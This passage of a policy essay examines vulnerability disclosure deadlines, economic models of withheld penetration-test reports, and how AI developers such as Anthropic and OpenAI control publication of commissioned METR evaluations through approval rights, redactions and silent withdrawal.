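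The timing of rediscovery matters for deadlines too. A second report arrived within a month for 6.9% of Chrome flaws and 13.9% of Android flaws, and within a year for 10.2% and 21.9%. If attackers had behaved like these reporters, publishing on day 30 instead of day 90 would have avoided at most about three rediscoveries per 100 flaws in Chrome and eight in Android, because most rediscoveries happened in the first month. But the one-year figures are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once there is a patch.

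The paper also has some evidence on whether severe flaws need shorter deadlines. Bugcrowd told the researchers that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had been rediscovered, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two categories. These figures don't support the idea that severe flaws are more likely to be found twice, which would be one reason for Anthropic to give them a shorter deadline. But bounty hunters may not look for the same flaws as attackers.

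### Rediscovery now

Silvanovich and Anthropic both gave more frequent rediscovery as a reason for shorter deadlines, but neither gave a number.

Both are well placed to notice a change, since they report many flaws and hear from vendors when someone else has already reported one. But both were also explaining a decision they had already made. The claim is still plausible, because people used to search for flaws with different skills and habits, and now thousands of people can point the same few models at the same code.

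On its public dashboard, Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November 2, 2026. The confirmed findings include real flaws that someone else had already reported, but Anthropic does not say how many, so the dashboard does not give the missing rate.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the findings the company had reported were duplicates of its other findings, and in November it lowered three of its totals, partly for this reason. These duplicates are not independent discoveries, but if repeated searches by one company's models keep finding the same flaws, an attacker with a similar model might well find them too.

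VulnCheck noticed several flaws that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them to the maintainer. The maintainers may have found these flaws themselves, or another finder may have reported them. In one case, a company called AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Different finders also reported the PHP flaws at nearly the same time. These cases show that rediscovery can now happen very quickly, but not how often it does, because people remember coincidences and nobody lists the flaws that only one party found.

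If searching for flaws really has become easy, that affects whether to disclose them at all, as well as how long the deadline should be. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game between vendors, users and a hacker. A vendor that releases an update also reveals the flaw to the hacker, and users must decide whether installing the update is worth the trouble. In this game, revealing flaws can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for new ones. An update gives such a hacker little that he could not have found alone, but it greatly helps a hacker who finds searching difficult. Easier searching with AI would therefore strengthen the case for disclosure, even though it makes users less safe overall.

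### After the patch

Faster patches help users only if users install them in time. Suppose the payroll vendor releases its patch on day 47 and an employer takes 30 days to install it. If attackers need 22 days to work out the flaw and build an exploit, the employer is exposed for eight days. If attackers need no time, which is Silvanovich's working assumption, the employer is exposed for all 30 days.

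(The 22 days are borrowed from RAND's figure, which covers building an exploit for a flaw that is already known. Working from a patch adds the step of finding out what changed.)

Under that assumption, a deadline can shorten the time before the patch but not the 30 days after it, unless publication persuades the employer to install the patch sooner. A vendor that installs updates automatically could protect its customers more than one that patches two weeks earlier and leaves installation to them. Project Zero's figures on repair times don't capture this difference because they only cover the time until a patch is available.

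### An example with assumed numbers

The earlier comparison of waiting and publishing used a daily chance of rediscovery, but a yearly rate is easier to use for longer periods. If attackers find a given flaw at a constant rate of *r* per year, the chance that at least one finds it within *n* days is 1 − exp(−*rn*/365).

The table uses two rediscovery rates. A rate of 0.15 gives about a 14% chance of rediscovery in a year, close to what Herr and colleagues found for Firefox. A rate of 2 gives an 86% chance and represents a world where AI has made rediscovery common. The other assumptions are that a vendor without a deadline takes 180 days to release a patch, and that 4% of flaws become public without a patch under a 90-day deadline, compared with 20% under a 30-day deadline. The totals add rediscoveries and unpatched disclosures, treating each as equally harmful.

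| Policy | Rediscovered while secret, *r* = 0.15 | Total per 100 flaws | Rediscovered while secret, *r* = 2 | Total per 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, patch on day 180 | 7.1% | 7 | 63% | 63 |
| 90 days, 4% unpatched | 3.6% | 8 | 39% | 43 |
| 30 days, 20% unpatched | 1.2% | 21 | 15% | 35 |

At the lower rate, a 90-day deadline is about as good as none, and a 30-day deadline is much worse than either. Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 prevents about two rediscoveries per 100 flaws but leads to 16 more flaws being disclosed without a patch. At the higher rate, the same cut prevents about 24 rediscoveries, so the shorter deadline is better. The two deadlines are equally good when *r* is about 1.2.

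The advantage does not keep growing as attackers get faster. If *r* is above about 22, attackers find the average flaw in less than 17 days, and a 30-day deadline usually comes too late to help. Users then need defences that work before anyone reports the flaw.

Assuming that publication and rediscovery do equal harm favors the 30-day deadline for flaws like the missing check. A spy who rediscovers the flaw may use it quietly against one company, while publication could let every thief use it at once. If publication does twice as much harm as rediscovery, *r* has to reach about 3.3 for the 30-day deadline to be safer. If it does more than about 2.4 times as much, the 30-day deadline is never safer. For a flaw that forms one link in a difficult chain, publication may do less harm than rediscovery by a capable attacker. If it does half as much, a rate of about 0.5 is enough.

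The calculation also assumes that the flaw stays secret for the whole period. Many vendors patch before the deadline, which ends the secrecy early and reduces the benefit of a shorter deadline.

Vendors may miss more than the assumed 20% of 30-day deadlines. In Project Zero's list for 2026, 21 of 57 fixes (37%) took more than 60 days. If vendors did not speed up, at least that share would miss a 30-day deadline, and the shorter deadline would expose at least 33 more unpatched flaws per 100. The 24 rediscoveries it would prevent at the higher rate would not make up for that.

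Volunteer projects may have even more trouble. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 (6%). By November 2, the share had doubled to 12%, but the number without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The November count excludes duplicates that the May count may have included, and some reports may be false alarms or too recent for a patch. Even so, maintainers had not replied to 1,452 of the 5,087 reports, and a shorter deadline is unlikely to make those maintainers work faster.

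The case for 90 days is therefore stronger than the case for 30. Even at the old, low estimates of rediscovery, a 90-day deadline leaves users little worse off than a six-month wait, and it becomes clearly better as rediscovery rises. Anyone who sets a 30-day deadline is betting that rediscovery has risen a great deal and that vendors will learn to patch much faster. Project Zero's gradual schedule gives vendors time to learn. Anthropic is making the same bet in January with less notice, although it reduces the risk by allowing extensions and sending a patch where it can.

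### A better test

Anthropic's change could provide better evidence than any available so far. Anthropic says that reports already in progress on January 1, 2027 will keep their old deadlines, so a maintainer who receives a serious report on December 31 will have 90 days, while one who receives a similar report the next day will have 30. Both groups of maintainers will deal with the same finder and have access to the same AI tools, so a large difference in repair times would probably be due to the deadline.

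The comparison would fail if Anthropic rushed its hardest reports out before the change, or if maintainers expected Anthropic to let deadlines slip again. The comparison would also measure only how fast maintainers patch. To show how much risk the shorter period removes, Anthropic would have to publish how many of its findings someone else had already reported, and when. It already marks such findings as duplicates on the page it publishes for each flaw, so it would mostly need to count them and add the dates.

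## What outsiders can infer from a withheld report

A vendor cannot silence an uninvited finder indefinitely, but it can withhold a report that it paid for. If customers know that it is withholding a report, they can assume the worst and pay less, so the vendor may do better by publishing. Whether customers can draw this inference depends mainly on what they know about the test.

### Why silence should look bad

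In a hypothetical market with many payroll vendors, testers have given each product a security score from 0 to 100, and every score is equally common. A vendor may publish its score or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Employers pay in proportion to the score they expect.

If no vendor publishes, employers expect the average score, 50, from all of them. This undervalues vendors that score above 50, so they publish. The silent vendors now average 25, and employers who realize this will pay them less. Vendors between 25 and 50 therefore publish too, which lowers the average among those still silent to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a vendor with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

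Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Buyers can reach these conclusions without going through successive rounds or having any experience of the seller, and the result holds even for a monopolist.

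The argument requires that buyers can check a seller's statements, and that explaining and checking them costs almost nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who chooses which facts to report. He pointed out that buyers must also be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back, as if they could verify the claim "I have reported everything I know."

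It matters who owns a penetration test report because testers usually sign a confidentiality agreement and customers may not know that the report exists.

### When nobody knows whether a test took place

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers might withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. One reason is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information to release.

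Suppose testers have examined only a share *p* of the payroll vendors, chosen without regard to quality. An untested vendor cannot prove that it has no report, so a vendor with a bad report can pass for an untested one.

A tested vendor publishes if its score is above some threshold *t* and otherwise stays silent. At the threshold, it must be indifferent between the two, so *t* has to equal the average quality of all silent vendors, which is what employers pay for. Of all vendors, a share 1 − *p* are untested and average 50. Another *pt*/100 have been tested and are hiding scores that average *t*/2. Therefore:

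*t* = [50(1 − *p*) + (*pt*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*/100]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

*pt*² + 200(1 − *p*)*t* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 0

Its positive solution simplifies to:

*t* = 100√(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Share of vendors tested | Threshold *t* | Share of all vendors that stay silent | Share of silent vendors hiding a report |
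|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

As the share of vendors that have been tested, *p*, approaches 1, the score below which they stay silent, *t*, falls to 0 and unravelling is complete again. But when half the vendors have been tested, a vendor that scored 5 can stay silent and get the same price as one that scored 41.

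Employers do not overpay on average, because silent vendors' products do average 41, but employers cannot tell which of those vendors are dangerous. Untested vendors also lose, because their products average 50 but are priced as if they averaged 41.

Silence is therefore stronger evidence of a withheld report when testing is common. If nine vendors in ten commission tests, about two-thirds of the silent ones are withholding a report. If only one in ten does, a customer has little reason to suspect any particular silent vendor, and nearly half of the tested vendors can withhold their reports.

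### When clients choose to hide a rating

In this example, chance determines which vendors have reports. In practice, vendors choose whether to pay for a test, and their choice may depend on what they expect the test to find. In *The ownership of ratings*, Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada (2009) studied firms that make this choice and asked when a rating agency would sell its client the right to hide the result.

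One example is Standard & Poor's, which first rated the corporate governance of an American company in 2003. It published a rating only if the company agreed, and promised not to reveal which companies had asked for one. The agency said that most kept their ratings private. These terms closely resemble those of a confidential penetration test.

In the 2007 working-paper version, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues assume that a firm knows its own quality only to within *θ*. A rating costs *c* to produce and reveals the firm's true quality. Neither the firm nor the rating agency can falsify it, and investors draw correct conclusions from whatever they see. After learning the result, the two may renegotiate whether to publish it.

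In the model, if investors can see that a firm has hired a rating agency, unravelling leads firms to disclose every rating. Firms can hide ratings only if the hiring is secret and they are unsure of their own quality beforehand, since a firm that knew it would get a bad rating wouldn't pay for one.

The number of agencies also affects whether ratings become public. When all levels of quality are equally common, a monopoly agency rates every firm, and all the ratings become public. It profits from rating even weak firms because this makes a firm without a rating look worse, so stronger firms will pay more to be rated. When two agencies compete and a rating costs no more than a quarter of the range of quality, firms hide some ratings if *θ* is greater than *c* and none otherwise. If contracts also cannot depend on the result, competing agencies charge the client a flat fee of *c* for ownership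 of its rating.

The comparison between *θ* and *c* is easier to follow on the 100-point scale. Suppose a test costs as much as 10 points of quality, and vendors can estimate their own scores to within 5 points. The least confident vendor that buys a test expects to score about 20, and outsiders treat a silent vendor as if it scored about 10. The buyer will score at least about 15, which is still better than silence, so it will publish whatever the testers find. If estimates can be wrong by 20 points, the least confident buyer expects about 22 but could score as low as 2. Outsiders now treat a silent vendor as if it scored about 14, so a buyer that scores less than that will hide the result.

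Much of this fits penetration testing. Testing firms compete, often charge fixed fees and keep their clients' names confidential. Vendors hire them because they don't know what flaws their own products have. Client-owned reports could therefore become standard even if few clients intend to hide findings.

But the model does not explain widespread hiding. In the second example, only about 2% of tested vendors hide their scores, whereas most of Standard & Poor's clients hid theirs. One likely reason, at least for security, is that in the model a rating is useful only for showing to others. A penetration test also helps find and repair flaws, so a vendor may buy one even if it expects never to publish the report.

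### Why security reports are harder to interpret

Unlike a count of apples, a published security report can help attackers, so a vendor loses something by publishing it. The effect of this loss is easy to calculate when employers know that every vendor has been tested. According to Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a firm that loses *c* by publishing will do so only if its quality is above a threshold *T*, where *T* − *c* equals the average quality of the silent firms. In the payroll market that average is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If the loss is equivalent to 20 points, every vendor below 40 stays silent. If it is 50 points or more, no vendor publishes, and employers can conclude nothing from the silence.

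*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that unravelling can still lead to full disclosure when disclosing has a small cost, if each firm's value is at least as great as its cost. That condition fails here, because a vendor with a score of 5 would lose more by publishing than its product is worth.

A short summary is easier to publish than the full report, but the vendor decides what goes into it. Suppose the testers examined ten parts of the payroll product and the summary has room for three. In a version of Milgrom's model where buyers can absorb only a limited number of facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. Buyers then assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact they were shown. Employers can do this only if they know that the testers examined ten parts. If the summary omits this, they may think that the testers examined only three parts and found them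 all sound.

A vendor can hide whole tests. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a sender who leaves out some of its poor returns and presents the rest as a shorter trading record. A payroll vendor that has commissioned four tests could likewise publish the two with good results as if they were the only ones.

Some customers could not interpret the results even if they had them. Grossman's example is a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research would take years of medical training to explain. Similarly, if the report lists twelve flaws in how the product handles sessions and permissions, an employer without technical staff may not know whether that is a bad result or evidence of a thorough test.

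Grossman's solution for such cases is a warranty against something the buyer can observe. The payroll vendor could promise to repay any salary that a thief redirects through its software. The promise would be expensive for a vendor that knew its product was weak, so employers could learn something from a refusal to make it, without reading a report. However, Grossman's basic proof assumes that the buyer cannot affect the risk. An employer can increase it by ignoring a patch for months, and the two sides might argue for a long time about whose negligence allowed the theft.

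Vendors may have little reason to reveal more, even to well-informed customers, if those customers are only deciding whether to buy. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that unravelling may be incomplete when the receiver has only a few options. Suppose employers will buy any product with an expected score of at least 60, and every vendor that scores 20 or more shows them a certificate saying only that. The certified vendors average 60, so employers buy from all of them. A vendor with a 95 already has the sale and gains nothing by revealing its exact score. Because high scorers stay silent too, employers can't take silence as a sign of a low score, and a vendor with a 21 also makes the sale.

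Finally, people may not be sceptical enough when a report is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders in a laboratory game disclosed good information and withheld bad. Many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld information was unless they got repeated feedback. A company that buys payroll software once every few years gets very little feedback of this kind.

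Some vendors can gain by staying silent even if only a minority of customers are trusting. Suppose customers know that every vendor has been tested, but a quarter of them assume a silent vendor is average and offer the price for a score of 50. The rest reason correctly and offer *t*/2, where *t* is the score below which vendors stay silent. If a silent vendor receives the average of these offers, then *t* = 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × *t*/2, so *t* = 20. A fifth of vendors then stay silent, although the market would have unravelled completely if every customer had reasoned correctly.

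There is also some evidence that firms are more open than the theory implies. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or because they fear lawsuits. Some vendors may publish unflattering reports for the same reasons.

### Announcing the test without the result

A public notice that a test is taking place would remove the uncertainty in Dye's model. For the payroll product, the notice might name the testing firm and state that the firm will examine version 8 for two weeks in March, with the source code and a login for each type of user, but will not examine the mobile app. Attackers would learn that the app may be worth examining, but nothing about the missing check.

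The vendor has to commit to announcing a test before it sees the results. Otherwise, only vendors with good results will announce their tests. The contract could require the testing firm to post the notice on the first day. Project Zero's early notices similarly name a product and a date without describing the flaw. An attestation letter is less useful to outsiders, because the client receives it after the test and can choose who sees it. The notice also wouldn't work if a client could leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part.

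The scope stated in the notice lets customers see how much a summary has left out. The date matters because firms can wait for a convenient moment to disclose. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, show that a firm may delay disclosure when investors don't know whether or when it became informed, and that bad news about the market can prompt it to disclose. A payroll vendor might keep a mediocre report from March private until October, when thieves rob a competitor's customers and the report looks reassuring by comparison. With a dated notice, customers could have asked for the results in April.

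Outsiders would not need the full report. The vendor could repair the missing check, then publish the number and severity of the findings and say which ones it had fixed. This would harm the vendor much less than giving attackers a description of its internal systems, so more vendors would find publication worthwhile. Vendors would also have a reason to make the repairs first, because the summary would look better.

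How much more the public would learn depends on whether vendors would still commission tests. In the Dye example with half the vendors tested, 29% of all vendors publish when tests are secret. If notices reveal that the tests took place and no vendor avoids testing as a result, all the tested vendors publish, and the share rises to 50%.

The ratings model is less encouraging. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that mandatory disclosure either reduces the number of firms that seek ratings or leaves it unchanged. Public hiring should have the same effect in their model, since every rating would become public anyway. With the earlier figures of 20 points of uncertainty and a cost of 10, notices would reduce the share of vendors that buy tests from about 78% to 75%. The share with public results would also fall slightly, from 76% to 75%, because the vendors that stopped testing would outnumber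 those that had been hiding their scores.

Notices therefore work best where vendors have other reasons to test. European financial firms already have to test the systems behind their important functions, so they could not avoid a notice by cancelling the test. Large customers could create the same pressure by buying only from vendors that announce a test every year. A small vendor with no such obligations might skip testing to avoid the notice, which would be worse for its customers than a private report that led to repairs.

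Another remedy, a rule against half-truths, could require a vendor that quotes one favourable finding to reveal the related bad ones. Dye (2022) finds that a broad definition of half-truths leads managers to disclose a wider range of information, and that a duty to update earlier statements produces more disclosure over time. But a firm that has to tell the whole truth may prefer to say nothing, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of research on the subject. A notice would show outsiders that the firm had made that choice.

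Making vendors pay damages for withholding a report could also backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 result by Dye in which higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more profitable.

### The people a notice does not protect

Unravelling works through the price the next customer is willing to pay, so it helps much less for employers that already use the payroll product and would need a year to replace it. They can infer from a missing summary that the testers probably found something serious, but not that they should close the self-service page. To learn that, they need the vendor to issue an advisory or a finder to publish the details.

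The employees are in a worse position, because they never chose the product. Suppose a less secure system saves an employer $2,000 a year but exposes its staff to an extra $5,000 in expected thefts. If the employer reimburses only a fifth of the losses, it still comes out $1,000 ahead with the cheaper system. It might buy that system even after reading the full report, in which case inferring the flaws from a withheld report would not change its decision either.

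## Commissioned evaluations of AI developers and the right to publish

Like the employees in the payroll example, many of the people an AI model could harm never chose to use it. They may also be unable to test it, because developers use some of their strongest models internally before releasing them, or never release them. For information about these models, the public relies on the developers and on commissioned evaluators, outside bodies that assess a developer by agreement and usually get access the public lacks.

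One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It attaches notes to many of its reports explaining how much control the developer had over the text. The terms have varied widely since 2025, even between reports on the same company.

### How the agreements resemble a test contract

Like a penetration tester, METR has access to nonpublic information and promises to protect it. METR sorts this information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company is developing it, and they refer to it by a codename.

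METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, although developers have given it access and free tokens, the units in which they normally charge for using a model. Unlike a penetration tester, who still earns a fee after giving up the right to publish, METR gives up some of that right in exchange for access. Because METR wants to inform the public, that access is of limited use unless it can publish what it learns.

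### When OpenAI had to approve the text

In 2025 METR's agreements with OpenAI were much like a tester's contract. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5 in August and a review of OpenAI's safety tests on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, in October. OpenAI had trained a copy of gpt-oss for harmful uses to see whether a malicious user could push it past the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement that required it to share its post with OpenAI "for review and approval". The GPT-5 report had gone through a similar process.

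OpenAI also set the review's scope. It wanted recommendations about catastrophic risk that would improve its tests or add new ones and that it could carry out within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, probably because it considered one of the urgent recommendations only partly addressed. In that recommendation, METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's capabilities were "High". OpenAI said that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but did not reveal them.

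METR says that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions of either report. The review led to one material edit to the gpt-oss post, the removal of a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The comparison concerned the recommendation about criteria, which was the one urgent point that OpenAI had not fully addressed. That may be a coincidence, and METR still published its criticism, but readers lost evidence that might have helped them judge OpenAI's response.

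A company's right to approve a report can also affect the report even if the company deletes nothing. An evaluator who knows that the company must approve the text may leave a doubtful criticism out of the first draft, and a list of later edits would not show the omission.

### A report that companies could leave unnoticed

The next agreement removed the approval right. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public version. The companies received a draft of that version a week before publication, but only as a courtesy.

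METR called this "a meaningful improvement" over agreements that required approval. However, it had also allowed the companies to leave an assessment without the public learning that they took part. A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information.

When a company leaves an assessment without public notice, the results can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join, two of them have a serious weakness, and one of those two leaves. The report then covers nine companies, one of which has the weakness, so readers put the rate at 11% when it is 20%. Nobody outside METR and the companies can tell whether anything like this happened in the pilot.

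The companies also had the right to redact non-public information about themselves from the report. METR disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. If the report mentions no redaction, details may therefore still be missing, but only ones that METR did not consider important enough to report.

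METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relationships affected the work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it was slow to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

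The public probably lost more from the decision to avoid comparisons than from the missing claims. A customer choosing between two developers would want to know which takes more care, and a developer that ranked last would have a reason to improve. But comparisons would not have worked well while companies could leave silently, since a company that expected to rank last could have left.

### Four sets of terms at Anthropic

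Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed these assessments under several sets of terms. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR had read the unredacted version and could describe the redactions in the public one.

In May METR (2026) published a critical review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

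The review shows that an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still publish harsh criticism of it. It would be stronger evidence of independence if METR had also disagreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. METR also did not examine every choice about secrecy. Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

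The terms gave Anthropic more control in September, when METR (2026) wrote a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version, so the result was closer to a jointly agreed statement than to an independent report. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, although METR had ten business days to run some tests of its own.

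Anthropic had even more formal control over a review published on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could redact any part of the text and had a contractual right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes that did not alter its conclusions.

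A company's decision not to veto a review is weak evidence that it tolerates criticism. Readers see only the reviews the company allowed, so they would also need to know how many it blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that this agreement predated Anthropic's new policy on evaluators, and they expected future agreements to have different terms.

### Employee-like access and the right to mention redactions

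Anthropic announced the new policy on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with several other organisations.

Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

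METR had described its own approach to risk assessment the day before. The new terms applied to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

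The table compares the main agreements. "Probably" marks an inference from the published terms.

| Evaluation | Could the company stop publication? | Could it redact? | Could METR disclose redactions? | Would the public know of a withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss, August and October 2025 | Yes, OpenAI had to approve the text | Yes, through the approval process | It described the one material edit to the gpt-oss post | Probably not |
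| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but each company could withdraw | Yes, non-public information about itself | Yes, but it did so only for highly relevant ones | No |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 20, 2026 | Yes, by veto | Yes, any part | It disclosed that there were none | Probably not |
| Assessment of Anthropic's R&D, November 5, 2026 | Probably not | Yes, any non-public information | Yes, and whether its findings depended on them | Probably, because Anthropic had announced the work |

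The last column depends partly on timing. METR had been at Anthropic for about nine weeks when the company announced the arrangement, so Anthropic could have ended the work before then without anyone noticing. An announcement on the first day would have prevented this, as with the public notice of a penetration test.

### What Anthropic removed in November

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual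 requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

METR published some of the support for this conclusion, an analysis in which a combined benchmark score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the published numbers are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the rate.

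The unpublished evidence helped METR settle on a figure near two, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR puts it. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. (Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same computing power.)

According to METR, much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR to have reported the missing material accurately and to have judged correctly what it means, which METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure about.

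METR had the right to mention the redactions, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, a reader might have thought the benchmark analysis was METR's main evidence, and either trusted the conclusion too much or dismissed it as poorly supported.

The access also let METR correct a public claim. In a public report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

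METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review under the same redaction terms, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let this criticism appear, which suggests that it was not using its right to redact simply to avoid embarrassment. But the missing evidence could have made the criticism stronger, and outsiders cannot check.

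Anthropic also influenced the assessment without redacting anything. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it. The effect is similar to adding a system to a penetration test's exclude list after testing has begun.

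### A request from Parliament

Three weeks after METR published its assessment, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. Anthropic refused on December 4. Writing for the company, White (2026) said in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

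The committee's chair replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that even if Anthropic had a reason not to publish information, it could still share it privately with a committee that had to judge the risks to the country.

Byrne's argument is hard to answer on the grounds White gave, because competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, and might doubt that a parliamentary committee can protect documents as well as METR does. But those concerns would be a reason to seek agreement on safeguards, such as letting members read the report in a secure room, before refusing. European financial regulators already read confidential penetration test reports under rules that let firms remove the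 most sensitive details.

Showing the report to the committee would add a second group of readers who do not depend on Anthropic for access. Committee members would still need expert help, because the evidence can be interpreted in several ways. They also could not publicly explain exactly why they agreed or disagreed with METR, so other scientists would have to take one more judgement on trust.

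### The developers' case for control

Developers want to protect their trade secrets, keep their systems secure and avoid publishing details that could help someone misuse a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, raises all three concerns in its report on outside assessments. To repeat a developer's tests exactly, an evaluator might need techniques that reveal sensitive information, or infrastructure that the developer cannot share safely. Documents about a model's safeguards may also contain enough detail to help someone defeat them.

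This last argument is the easiest to accept. If an evaluator found a sequence of questions that got a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, publishing the sequence would help attackers, much as publishing the script for the payroll flaw would. Without seeing the questions, readers could still learn that the safeguard had failed, how serious the failure was and whether the developer had fixed it. The developer would therefore need a right to redact the method, but not the finding.

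Trade secrets are a harder case because disclosing a secret about AI research can also create a safety risk. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, the Associated Press reported a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point. A company has a commercial reason to hide methods that would speed up its rivals, and if faster AI development is dangerous, it may also have a good public reason. Outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which reason mattered more, and the company may not be entirely sure either.

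Some redacted information should become less sensitive with time. A measure of algorithmic progress that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in two years. A developer could agree in advance to review each redaction after a fixed period, similar to a disclosure deadline but with no patch to wait for. The public would get the evidence too late to act on the finding, but could still use it to check the evaluator's judgement.

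How much control over publication is reasonable also depends on why the company uses an evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum describes some assessors as adding expertise to a company's own team, for example when it lacks specialists in a certain field. Their job is much like that of penetration testers, and a confidential report makes sense for the same reasons. Other assessors check whether a company's claims are accurate. If the company wants the public to rely on that check, it has less reason to object when the public asks to see the evidence.

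### The case for publishing the evidence

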